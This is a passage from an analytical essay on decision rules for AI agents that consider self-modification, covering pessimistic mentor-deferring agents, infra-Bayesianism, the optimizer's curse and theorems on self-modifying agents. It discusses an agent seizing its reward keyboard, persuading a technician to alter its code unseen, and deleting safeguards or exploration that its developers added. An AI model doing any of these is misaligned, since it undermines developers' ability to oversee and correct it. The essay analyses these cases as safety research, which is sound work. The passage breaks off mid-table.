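The first main result is that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of the mentor's policy, or exceeds it, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the agent does better. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other 1/2. However pessimistic it is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

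The other result is about safety. For any event E that has never happened, as β approaches 1, so does the probability that E either never happens or is first caused by the mentor rather than the agent. The designers don't have to know how to describe E, so the theorem covers kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

The proof uses a copy of the true world that is identical until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until E happens, both make the same predictions, so no evidence can lower the copy's weight relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the copy probably stays in the agent's set, in which case any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then takes an action with a positive worst-case value, or defers to the mentor if no such action exists.

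The probability that the agent never causes E first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior weight of the gloomy copy. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 limits the risk to 1 percent, while a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing.

The agent is equally reluctant to cause a good event for the first time. Some first-time events, such as its thousandth action, will happen whatever it does. A copy that predicts disaster at that point gives every action a value of zero, so if the copy is in the set, the agent hands the decision to its mentor. When the reward afterwards is positive, the agent discards that copy. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards always exceed some positive minimum, and prove that such moments then occur only finitely often.

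Both results assume that the true world is among the agent's models. The performance result also requires the mentor's actual policy to be among the agent's models of the mentor, and it doesn't establish how long the agent will take to catch up. The safety result requires E to be simple enough for the agent's list to include a model that detects it. Nobody could run the agent with a rich list of models, because the calculations are intractable. Cohen and Hutter hope that tractable approximations will preserve the results, but they don't prove this.

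### Can a change of code be an unprecedented event?

In this model, the agent's actions affect only its observations and rewards, never the formula that picks the actions. A real program's actions may affect the hardware it runs on, so one would like to apply the safety theorem to the event "my own code changes".

Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of possible histories of actions, observations and rewards, each ending with an action. "The agent sends the command to install new code" fits this definition, and a short program could check for it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore probably never be the first to send that command. If the gloomy copy has a prior weight of 0.01 and β is 0.999, the probability that the agent never does so is at least 90 percent. As long as the copy stays in the agent's set of models, the agent refuses no matter how large the gain or how small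 the measured failure rate, much as it would under maximin.

Hidden changes are harder to include, because a technician whom the agent has persuaded might alter the agent's code without leaving a trace in its observations. The same history could then occur in two worlds, one where the code was altered and one where it wasn't, so the change itself isn't an event in the required sense. One could instead define E as the set of histories whose last action would probably lead to a change of code in the true world. The theorem allows this definition because it covers catastrophes that nobody recognizes at the time. But checking whether a history belongs to that set might require simulating the machine that runs the agent, and the agent's list would have to include a model that can do so.

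The protection also wears off once the mentor has installed a patch and rewards have continued, because installing code then has a precedent and the gloomy copy is refuted. A narrower event, such as the first change to the approval layer, can still be unprecedented. But narrower events generally take longer to describe, so their gloomy copies will tend to have lower prior weights, and the designers will need a higher β. The agent would probably leave each new kind of upgrade to its developers and perhaps take over the routine ones. This seems sensible, provided the developers can judge the new kinds better than the agent can.

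Even a change that the mentor makes can end the guarantees. The theorems assume that the pessimistic policy picks every action that the mentor doesn't. If the mentor installs a flawed upgrade, a different program picks those actions from then on, and the theorems no longer apply to any event. This problem doesn't affect the guarantee about the agent's own first change, which covers only what the agent does before that change.

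An agent might also tamper with its reward. Suppose an operator types the reward into a keyboard. In one world-model, reward is the operator's satisfaction, and in another it is whatever number someone types. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. Cohen and Hutter argue that a worst-case agent with both models in its set would assign seizing the keyboard no more value than it has under the first model, which is presumably little. They call this argument informal and ask readers to be suspicious of it. That caution seems right, because the argument fails if the first model drops out of the set.

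The assumption that the true world-model is on the agent's list is particularly hard to satisfy for a self-modifying agent. To predict exactly what a change of code would do, a world-model would have to simulate the agent, which itself evaluates every world-model on the list, including that one. Such an agent needs hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to provide hypotheses that describe the world only partially (Filan, 2021, interviews Kosoy about the theory). *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they posted under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa, argues that any world containing the agent is too complex for the agent to describe exactly. The agent can still learn some of the world's properties. For example, it might learn that every other bit in a sequence is 0 and know nothing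 about the remaining bits. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with that property.

The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case, as under MMEU, so its guarantees are lower bounds. But the members of its sets contain more than probabilities. Each member is an *a-measure*, a pair (λμ, b) in which μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. It gives a plan with return f the value

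λ × E_μ(f) + b.

The lowest such value over the set is the plan's *lower expectation*. Before the agent has observed anything, λ can be 1 and b can be 0 throughout, which gives ordinary MMEU.

When the agent makes an observation, it keeps only the part of each μ that fits what it saw, without scaling that part back up to 1. It adds to b the value that its plan would have earned on the branches it has now ruled out:

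new b = old b + λ × (expected return on the ruled-out branches).

Diffractor and Vanessa explain the reason for the offset with a small game. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for them.

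If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" is better in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent plans to say it. If the coin lands heads, the better answer is "heads" in COPY and "tails" in REVERSE HEADS. Before the toss, a plan to say "heads" on heads is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while a plan to say "tails" on heads is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The second plan has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25, so an agent that can't randomize will plan to say "tails" however the coin lands.

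Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent simply updated each distribution, either answer would be worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both would have a worst case of 0 and the agent would have no reason to follow its plan. Under the infra-Bayesian update, each environment has a scale of 0.5, because it gave heads a probability of 0.5. The offset is what saying "tails" on tails would have contributed, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

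| Answer on heads | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the values from before the toss. The update only splits each one into a part the agent can still affect and a part it can't, so the ranking stays the same. The agent then subtracts a constant from each value and divides by a positive number, which doesn't change the ranking either.

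With the two memory designs, the same update leads the agent to install whichever one its developers offer, as it planned.

The scale factor also lets the agent learn. If the observation had a probability of 0.5 in one environment and 0.01 in another, the agent's next choice can change its value by at most 0.5 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The environment where the observation was less likely therefore tends to matter less, even though the agent never assigned a probability to either environment.

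The drawback is that the right choice depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose it had committed to giving the worse answer, "heads", if the coin landed tails. The offset in COPY would then be 0, and after seeing heads the agent would do better to say "heads". This dependence violates Al-Najjar and Weinstein's requirement that updating depend only on facts. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in 1993. Kosoy and Appel mainly added a way to combine it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards over many steps.

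### Environments that read the agent's policy

Kosoy and Appel also wanted the theory to handle environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds a small prize, and an opaque box holds a large one only if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. Developers create a similar problem when they read an agent's code before deciding whether to let it upgrade itself.

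Infra-Bayesianism represents the predictor by a set of environments, each with a fixed prediction built in. If the agent ever departs from that prediction, it gets an enormous reward, which Diffractor and Vanessa call Nirvana. An adversary that wants the agent to do badly will avoid environments where this would happen, so the agent can plan as though every prediction will be correct.

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend as an introduction, covers several such problems and states a theorem about when the method gives optimal results. The theorem requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that the environment must not react to what the agent would do in a situation it has no chance of reaching. Developers who never give permission to an agent that would misuse it seem to violate this condition, because they react to what the agent would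 do with permission it never gets. If they sometimes gave permission by mistake, the agent would have some chance of getting it, and the difficulty might disappear.

### A first implementation

Work on infra-Bayesianism was almost entirely theoretical until Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. As a check, they gave it a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the two agents behaved identically.

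In the first test of worst-case reasoning, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms that paid 1 or nothing. The first arm's chance of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7, the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process could reset both chances before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. At worst, it fell 0.3 per round behind the better arm, while a Bayesian agent certain that the first arm was better could fall 0.5 behind. This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents in general because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, one with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent would keep choosing the second arm even if the first paid more for a thousand rounds.

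The second test is closer to an unverifiable upgrade. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considered both kinds of world without giving them probabilities. Regret here means the expected shortfall in reward compared with the best policy for the true world.

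| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65.0% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action that looked best at the time. Other Bayesian agents, which explored by sampling from their beliefs, did almost as badly when they had the wrong prior, with a median regret of 595.2.

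The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused, but where most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. A regret of 39.6 equals the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times. The figures imply that choosing the better-paying arm gained about 0.4 per round in a safe world and lost about 9.6 in a risky one, so the break-even probability of a risky world was 0.4/10, or 0.04. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a probability of even 5 percent would therefore have avoided the trap once it knew which arm paid more often. The experiment makes a good case against relying on a confident guess that an upgrade is safe, but it doesn't show that a cautious prior would have done worse than a credal set.

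Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. Taking only the opaque box is best if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and taking both is best below that accuracy. The agent chose correctly in both cases. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

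These problems all have few outcomes and no states, so an action never changes which options the agent has later. Aryal and colleagues leave planning over several steps to future work. The experiments therefore don't test whether the agent keeps to a plan as it learns, which is the purpose of the offset. The agent also can't change itself in any of them.

### What infra-Bayesianism implies for an upgrade

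An infra-Bayesian agent also assumes that it will keep following whichever policy it is evaluating, so a change of code needs special treatment. One solution is to treat the upgraded agent as part of the environment. After the command to install, the present agent makes no more choices, and its successor acts in its place. Cohen and Hutter's agent could do the same, but their assumptions would require one of its world-models to predict the successor exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can simply bound the failure probability between 0.02 and 0.30 and leave the rest of the new algorithm's behavior open.

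With that hypothesis, the agent keeps its present design, as it did under MMEU. The theory provides a way for the agent to revise this range without abandoning its plans, but the agent still needs some other basis for the range itself.

An upgrade could also damage the agent's offsets, just as it could erase a resolute agent's stored plan, and the agent may be unable to reconstruct them from its present observations. If a new learning algorithm discarded the offsets as irrelevant to the future, the upgraded agent would rate both answers in the coin game equally and might say "heads", even if the rest of its code worked correctly.

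## Whether an expected-utility maximizer would install a more cautious rule

Cohen and Hutter's agents, like Kosoy and Appel's, use worst-case reasoning from the start. An agent that starts out maximizing expected utility would have to install a worst-case rule, and would judge that change, like any other upgrade, by its expected utility. A short argument shows that, under two assumptions, it can't gain by switching.

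### The no-gain argument

The first assumption is that payoffs depend only on what the agent does, so two rules that always lead to the same actions have the same consequences. The second is that the agent scores every policy π by EU(π), the policy's expected utility under the agent's present beliefs and utilities.

1. If the agent installs a rule r, it will follow some policy π_r, with a score of EU(π_r).
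2. If it keeps its own rule, it will follow a policy π* whose score is at least as high as that of any other available policy.
3. Since π_r is one of the available policies, EU(π_r) ≤ EU(π*).

Therefore, no other rule can score higher than the agent's own. Another rule can tie only if it never makes a choice the agent expects to be worse.

Step 2 needs some support, because a maximizer usually chooses one action at a time. Suppose it makes an observation o and then acts. The score of a policy is

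EU(π) = Σ P(o) × EU(π(o), given o).

If the action after one observation affects only what happens after that observation, the agent can maximize each term of the sum separately. A maximizer that conditionalizes does this. For longer sequences, the same reasoning applies from the last choice backwards.

The argument rules out reckless rules as well as cautious ones, and it doesn't establish whether the agent's beliefs are accurate. Suppose an agent puts the failure probability of the upgrade in the running example at 0.02 when the true rate is 0.30. The agent would calculate that MMEU lowers its expected utility by 8 units, when MMEU would actually raise it by 20.

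### The price of switching

The drawback of a cautious rule is the expected utility that the agent gives up by following it. In the running example, an MMEU agent always keeps its current design, and a minimax-regret agent with many copies upgrades two of every seven copies.

| Maximizer's p | Its own choice | Price of MMEU | Price of partial minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Upgrade | 8 | 5.71 |
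| 0.08 | Upgrade | 2 | 1.43 |
| 0.16 | Keep | 0 | 1.71 |
| 0.30 | Keep | 0 | 5.71 |

At p = 0.08, upgrading is worth 2 units. MMEU forgoes all of that gain, and partial minimax regret forgoes five sevenths of it. At p = 0.16, a full upgrade would lose 6 units, so the maximizer would also refuse it. MMEU then loses nothing compared with the maximizer, while partial minimax regret loses two sevenths of the 6 units.

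A maximizer with p = 0.16 would be indifferent to installing MMEU for this one choice. But a decision rule also governs later choices. If the agent expects half of its future offers to have a failure probability of 0.08 and half 0.16, with the same wide range each time, it would expect to lose an average of 1 unit per offer by installing MMEU and about 1.57 by installing partial minimax regret. Over 50 offers, the expected losses would total 50 units for MMEU and about 79 for partial minimax regret.

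### Two formal versions

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Everitt and three colleagues, proves a version of the no-gain argument for agents that act indefinitely. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. It can make almost any modification at any time.

How an agent chooses to modify itself depends on how it evaluates the future. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it does best by installing a utility function that gives everything the highest possible value. An *ignorant* agent predicts its future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions, so it is indifferent to modifications and may damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent predicts what the modified policy would do and judges the results by its present utility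 function. In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, but a realistic one wouldn't, because it would play worse chess afterwards.

The theorem assumes that a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, and that its beliefs about the world and its utilities may depend on the actions that follow from self-modifications but not on the modifications themselves. Under these assumptions, at every point the agent reaches, its current policy picks an action that is as good by the original utility function as the one its first policy would have picked. The proof is by induction. An agent that has chosen optimally so far can compare a successor that would choose optimally at the next step with one that would choose badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every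 observation a positive probability, the second successor has a lower expected value, and the agent doesn't install it.

Such an agent could install MMEU only if MMEU would choose equally well, by the agent's own standards, in every situation it might reach. The theorem allows a new policy that would choose badly in situations the agent never reaches, as well as changes that only save computing time. Everitt and colleagues point out that the utility function doesn't need a penalty for self-modification, which is useful because such a penalty might also block harmless improvements.

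They assume that the agent knows what each modification will do. That assumption fails for an unverifiable new learning algorithm, but it is fairly reasonable for a change of decision rule, because an agent can work out what MMEU would recommend in a given case.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that a maximizer with a wrong model of the world may not explore enough to discover the error. Designers can make it try random actions now and then, but this lowers its expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the exploration from its own code. A cautious safeguard that lowers its expected utility by 2 units per offer would give the agent the same kind of reason to remove it, even if the developers added the safeguard because they didn't trust the agent's probabilities.

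Demski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for *updateless* agents, which take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they observed anything. One type, UDT 1.1, uses its original beliefs to choose its whole policy at once. The result assumes "policy fairness", which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that includes a self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy without one, so the two have the same expected utility and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

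Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no realistic agent can decide in advance what to do in every situation. The other type, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time and may fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it presses red, although always pressing green would be better. An agent like this has a reason to change its rule, so a second theorem assumes that such traps don't arise.

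A third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure, but requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be, or to overestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. This weakness is tolerable for the question of caution, because the cases where UDT 1.0 fails to trust itself give it a reason to coordinate better but no reason to adopt worst-case reasoning.

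### When others respond to the rule

The first assumption fails if other agents can inspect a decision rule and treat its owner accordingly. The philosopher David Gauthier based an account of morality on this possibility in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards others who share it, because the disposition gives one the highest utility one can practically get from dealing with them. An agent with that disposition is called a *constrained maximizer*.

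Suppose two parties each get 3 if both keep an agreement and 1 if they make none. A party that breaks an agreement the other keeps gets 4. A constrained maximizer that others always recognize gets 3. An ordinary maximizer gets 4 if the other party trusts it and 1 if the other party sees through it. If the other party sees through it with probability d, its expected utility is 4 − 3d, which is less than 3 when d is more than one third.

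The obvious objection is that seeming trustworthy and then breaking the agreement would be better still. According to Parfit (2001), Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this, because they can't always hide their intentions. An AI system whose developers can read its code might be more translucent than a person, but only if they can understand the code.

The same reasoning could lead a maximizer to install MMEU. Suppose the developers will keep an agent in service only if it uses MMEU, and staying in service is worth 50 units to it. If it expects ten upgrade offers at p = 0.08, following the rule will lower its expected utility by 20, so installing it is a net gain of 30. But this reason to install MMEU comes entirely from the developers' preference. If they rewarded agents that took every upgrade, the maximizer would have an equally good reason to become reckless. And if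 they looked only at its decisions, it could refuse upgrades for as long as refusing raised its expected utility, without changing its rule.

Gauthier also held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit objects that this makes it rational to keep a promise even when we know that keeping it will be worse for us. The dispute matters less for a program, because once it has installed MMEU, it will refuse the upgrade whether or not refusing is rational. It might still restore its old rule later, so developers who want lasting caution have to examine whether a program following MMEU would do so.

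Predictors cause a different problem because they respond to what the agent would do in situations it may never face. Demski and colleagues discuss a standard case called counterfactual mugging. Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But an agent that conditionalizes on heads refuses, because paying would then only lose it $10.

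In this case, step 2 of the argument fails, because the action after heads affects the payoff after tails. A maximizer that expects to meet Omega would therefore want to switch to an updateless rule, which maximizes expected utility calculated from the agent's original beliefs. This rule still uses a single probability function, so it is no more cautious about unknown probabilities than the old one.

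How far the change should go depends on which of the agent's responses the predictor considers. In a variation, the coin has an unknown bias, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, the agent should ignore them and pay. Similarly, if developers simulated an agent's response to one tempting kind of upgrade and rewarded refusal, a maximizer would need a policy of refusing such upgrades but could keep maximizing everywhere else.

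### When calculation is expensive

Rules also differ in how much computation they require, which affects payoffs even when the resulting actions are the same. Suppose analyzing an upgrade would reveal a failure probability of either 0.08 or 0.16, equally often, and would use resources worth 1.2 units. Without the analysis, the average failure probability is 0.12, and refusing is better than accepting by 2 units. With it, the agent can accept only the upgrades with a failure probability of 0.08 and gain an average of 1 unit per offer, which is less than the 1.2 units the analysis uses. A maximizer would delete the analysis from its procedure and refuse all these offers.

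If it already knew that p could be as high as 0.30, installing MMEU would have the same effect. But suppose the analysis would reveal 0.04 or 0.12. The average is 0.08, upgrading without analysis is worth 2 units, and the analysis would again add only 1. The maximizer's best shortcut is to accept every offer, and with MMEU it would lose 2 units each time. The burden of calculation therefore favours simple rules, but whether they are cautious or bold depends on the offers. MMEU isn't always simple, since the agent may have to search a large credal set for the lowest expected utility.

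Limited computation also makes it less clear which beliefs the agent should use to score its rules. Demski and colleagues note that a reasoner that has only begun to think about a question may assign almost arbitrary probabilities to its answers. A policy that looks best by those probabilities is hardly worth committing to. They would like an agent to use what it works out later whenever that is advantageous, but they haven't yet found a satisfactory way to build such an agent.

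### The optimizer's curse

An agent may also expect to have overestimated the design it installs, even if each of its estimates is accurate on average. This is because it installs the design with the highest estimate, and a design is more likely to have the highest estimate if the agent has overestimated it. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

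Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let c be the design the agent chooses and b the one that is really best. The estimate for c is at least as high as the estimate for b, and the true value of c is no higher than the true value of b. Therefore

estimate(c) − true(c) ≥ estimate(b) − true(b).

If each estimate is right on average, the right side averages zero, so the left side averages zero or more.

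The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates and the noise in the estimates. When all the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overestimate of the winner is as follows.

| Number of candidates | Average overestimate, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Suppose an agent has ten new designs with the gains and losses of the running example, and each has a true failure probability of 0.16, so installing any of them loses 6 units on average. If the agent's estimates of that probability have a standard deviation of 0.05, its estimates of the advantage have a standard deviation of 5 units. The best-looking design will seem about 7.7 units better than it is, on average. Its apparent advantage will therefore be about +1.7 units, and an agent that takes that estimate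 at face value will install it.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the candidates really differ. For three candidates spaced one standard deviation apart, *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54, replacing the 0.22 that Smith and Winkler first reported because of an error in their simulation. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share their errors, as they may if the agent uses one method to assess all its designs. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, choosing the highest adds no further bias, but the shared error can still make every new design look better than keeping the present one.

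All this might seem a good reason to install a cautious rule. Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to correct the estimates and go on maximizing. The agent starts with a prior for the true values and updates it on the estimates, which it treats as noisy evidence. If the prior and the noise are both normal, the corrected value is

prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean), where k = (prior variance)/(prior variance + noise variance).

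Suppose the agent expects designs like these to have an average advantage of −6, with a standard deviation of 5. Then k is 0.5, and the apparent +1.7 becomes about −2.2. The agent keeps its present design, as an MMEU agent would, but it gets there by changing only its beliefs. If its prior and its model of the noise are right, the winner's corrected value is no longer too high on average, because the winner is chosen using only the estimates, which the correction already takes into account.

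Correction can look like ambiguity aversion. Suppose one design has an estimate of +3 with a noise standard deviation of 10, and another has an estimate of +2 with a noise standard deviation of 2. With the same prior, their corrected values are −4.2 and about +0.9, so the agent prefers the design it has measured more precisely. The resemblance disappears if the prior is favourable. With a prior mean of +6, a design with an estimate of −1 and a noise standard deviation of 10 has a corrected value of +4.6. More noise would now raise the design's corrected value, whereas under a worst-case rule a wider range of possible values can never make an option more attractive.

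Ben-Haim asks of the Bayesian remedy, "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions it needs. He proposes that the agent set a minimum acceptable value and choose the option that would still reach it under the largest errors. For a single design, this tolerance for error is

(estimate − minimum)/(scale of the noise).

If the minimum is 1, the first design above scores 0.2 and the second 0.5, so the agent prefers the second. If the minimum is 1.9, the first scores 0.11 and the second 0.05, so the agent prefers the first. If the minimum is 0, keeping the present design meets it whatever the errors are, so the agent doesn't upgrade. The rule needs no prior, but its result depends heavily on the minimum, which someone has to choose.

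An agent with many candidates can answer part of Ben-Haim's question, because the candidates' estimates are evidence about how widely the true values vary. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis uses the estimates in this way. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that Smith and Winkler used such an analysis, as did an article by the post's author a year later. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, give a method for drawing valid statistical conclusions about the best-performing candidate that adapts to the strength of the selection bias. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the curse to overfitting in machine learning and corrects the estimated performance of the chosen option.

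*Valuing Winners* (2026) shows, for randomized experiments, that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to pick the best candidate or to estimate how good the winner is. An agent that had to install one of ten equally noisy designs could skip the correction, because correcting would lower all the positive errors without changing how the designs rank. An agent that may keep its present design needs to know how good the winner is, because a small error can make a worse design look like an improvement.

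None of these methods helps much when the design is the first of its kind and the agent has no relevant estimates. In that case, Ben-Haim's question amounts to the objection that the maximizer's probabilities are falsely precise. Designers may find this a good reason not to build a maximizer, but it gives an existing maximizer no reason to switch to a more cautious rule, because it already has a prior and uses it to score the alternatives.

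An expected-utility maximizer can have reason to install a more cautious rule if it expects that it will fail to correct its estimates in future. Suppose it believes now that its later self will underestimate every failure probability by 0.05. A quarter of the upgrades it is offered will have a failure probability of 0.07, which it will estimate as 0.02. The rest will have a failure probability of 0.13, which it will estimate as 0.08. Its later self would accept them all and lose an average of 1.5 units per offer. If the range still reached 0.30, an MMEU agent would refuse them all and lose nothing, so the maximizer would rather install MMEU than keep its current rule. It would do even better to install an instruction to add 0.05 to every estimate, because its later self would then accept only the first group and gain an average of 0.75 units per offer. MMEU is the best choice only if the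 agent can't make that correction, for instance because it doesn't trust its later self to apply it.

### Agents that maximize imperfectly

Everitt's theorem applies to agents that always find the best action, which no real agent does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model to study agents that fall slightly short of this. The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts each later step by a further factor of γ < 1, so its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

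An *ε-optimizer* starts with a policy whose expected utility is within ε of the best possible. If it can modify itself, then by step t its expected loss from that point on, compared with going back to its first policy, can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The proof relies on discounting, which reduces a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent's total shortfall at the start is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum possible loss.

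Suppose γ is 0.99, so the maximum is 100, and ε is 0.1.

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 101 | 0.27 |
| 301 | 2.0 |
| 501 | 15 |
| 701 | 100 |

After about 690 steps, an agent that starts within 0.1% of the maximum may have modified itself into one that achieves nothing. With γ at 0.9 and the same relative starting error, this could happen after 66 steps.

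By contrast, when an agent optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or utilities, the limit on its loss does not grow with time. This is because the agent never installs a policy that looks worse by those beliefs or utilities. With γ at 0.99, Tětek and colleagues show that an agent whose probabilities for the next observation are off by up to 0.001 at every step loses at most about 18 units out of 100. If its utility function is off by up to 0.001 per step instead, it loses at most 0.2 units. A loss of 18 percent from such small errors is still considerable, so a limit that does not grow with time does not by itself make the agent safe.

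These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would decline this fast. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human can correct it. Still, the result gives a designer a good reason to limit self-modification by agents that optimize imperfectly, at least if the designer cares about the distant future and uses discounting only to keep the calculations manageable.

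From the agent's own point of view, the argument is weak. After discounting, it counts all the later damage as a loss of at most ε, here 0.1. A rule against modifying itself could therefore prevent a loss of at most 0.1, and the agent would reject the rule if it expected to gain more than that from future upgrades. MMEU wouldn't remove the problem either. An MMEU agent still accepts upgrades when its upper bound on the probability of failure is low enough, and an agent that makes mistakes in maximizing may also make mistakes about the bound.

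Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason explicitly about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. They add that knowing about the errors might not help, since the agent's reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors.

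## Whether cautious rules would choose to keep themselves

A decision rule is *self-endorsing* if an agent that uses it to choose among decision rules has no reason to replace it. Expected utility maximization is self-endorsing as long as payoffs depend only on what the agent does. An agent with a cautious rule can apply the same test, scoring rules by its own standard, such as their worst-case outcome. The cautious rule can fail if the agent decides one step at a time, because the agent can then end up carrying out a policy that the rule ranks below another.

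In the running example, an agent that uses maximin would choose to keep it. The agent scores its own rule at 0, because that rule keeps the present design, and scores any rule that would install the upgrade at −90. The agent would also keep maximin in the case of the two memory designs, where a coin toss decides which one the developers offer. Installing a design that doesn't work loses 0.50, so the agent refuses the offer whether it decides before or after the toss. But if the present design could also fail with a loss of 90, every rule would have the same worst outcome, and the agent would not object to installing even a reckless rule.

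### The least favourable prior

An MMEU agent fails the test with the two memory designs, and a result from game theory, the *minimax theorem*, identifies a rule that would do better. Let C be a closed, convex credal set, and let the available policies π include lotteries. Then

max over π of (min over P in C of EU_P(π)) = min over P in C of (max over π of EU_P(π)).

On the left, the agent picks a policy and an imagined opponent responds with the worst probability function for it. On the right, the opponent picks first and the agent responds with the best policy for that probability function. Both orders give the same result. The opponent's pick on the right is the *least favourable prior*, the member of the set under which even a well-informed maximizer would do worst. Grünwald and Halpern prove, for problems with finitely many observations, outcomes and actions, that the policy with the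 best worst case is also optimal for a maximizer with this prior. The set has to be convex because the opponent may want to randomize among its members, and a convex set contains their averages.

The chance c that the first memory design works is between 0.4 and 0.6, and installing a design costs 0.50 and returns 1.10 if it works. Before the toss, a maximizer that knew c would have an expected utility of

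0.5 × max(0, 1.10c − 0.50) + 0.5 × max(0, 0.60 − 1.10c).

This is 0.08 at either end of the range and falls to a minimum of 0.05 when c is between about 0.455 and 0.545. A credence of 0.5 is therefore a least favourable prior, and a maximizer with that credence installs whichever design the developers offer. The MMEU agent foresees that it will refuse both designs after the toss and get 0. Becoming that maximizer is worth 0.05 under every c in the agent's range, so the agent would willingly do so before the toss.

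The replacement would be a mistake if the developers later changed the terms. Suppose they stop using the coin and can only ever offer the first design. The best worst-case policy is then to refuse it, and a credence of 0.4 matches that policy. If they can only ever offer the second design, the matching credence is 0.6.

| What the developers may offer | Best worst-case policy | Its lowest expected utility | Values of c at which a maximizer does the same |
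|---|---|---|---|
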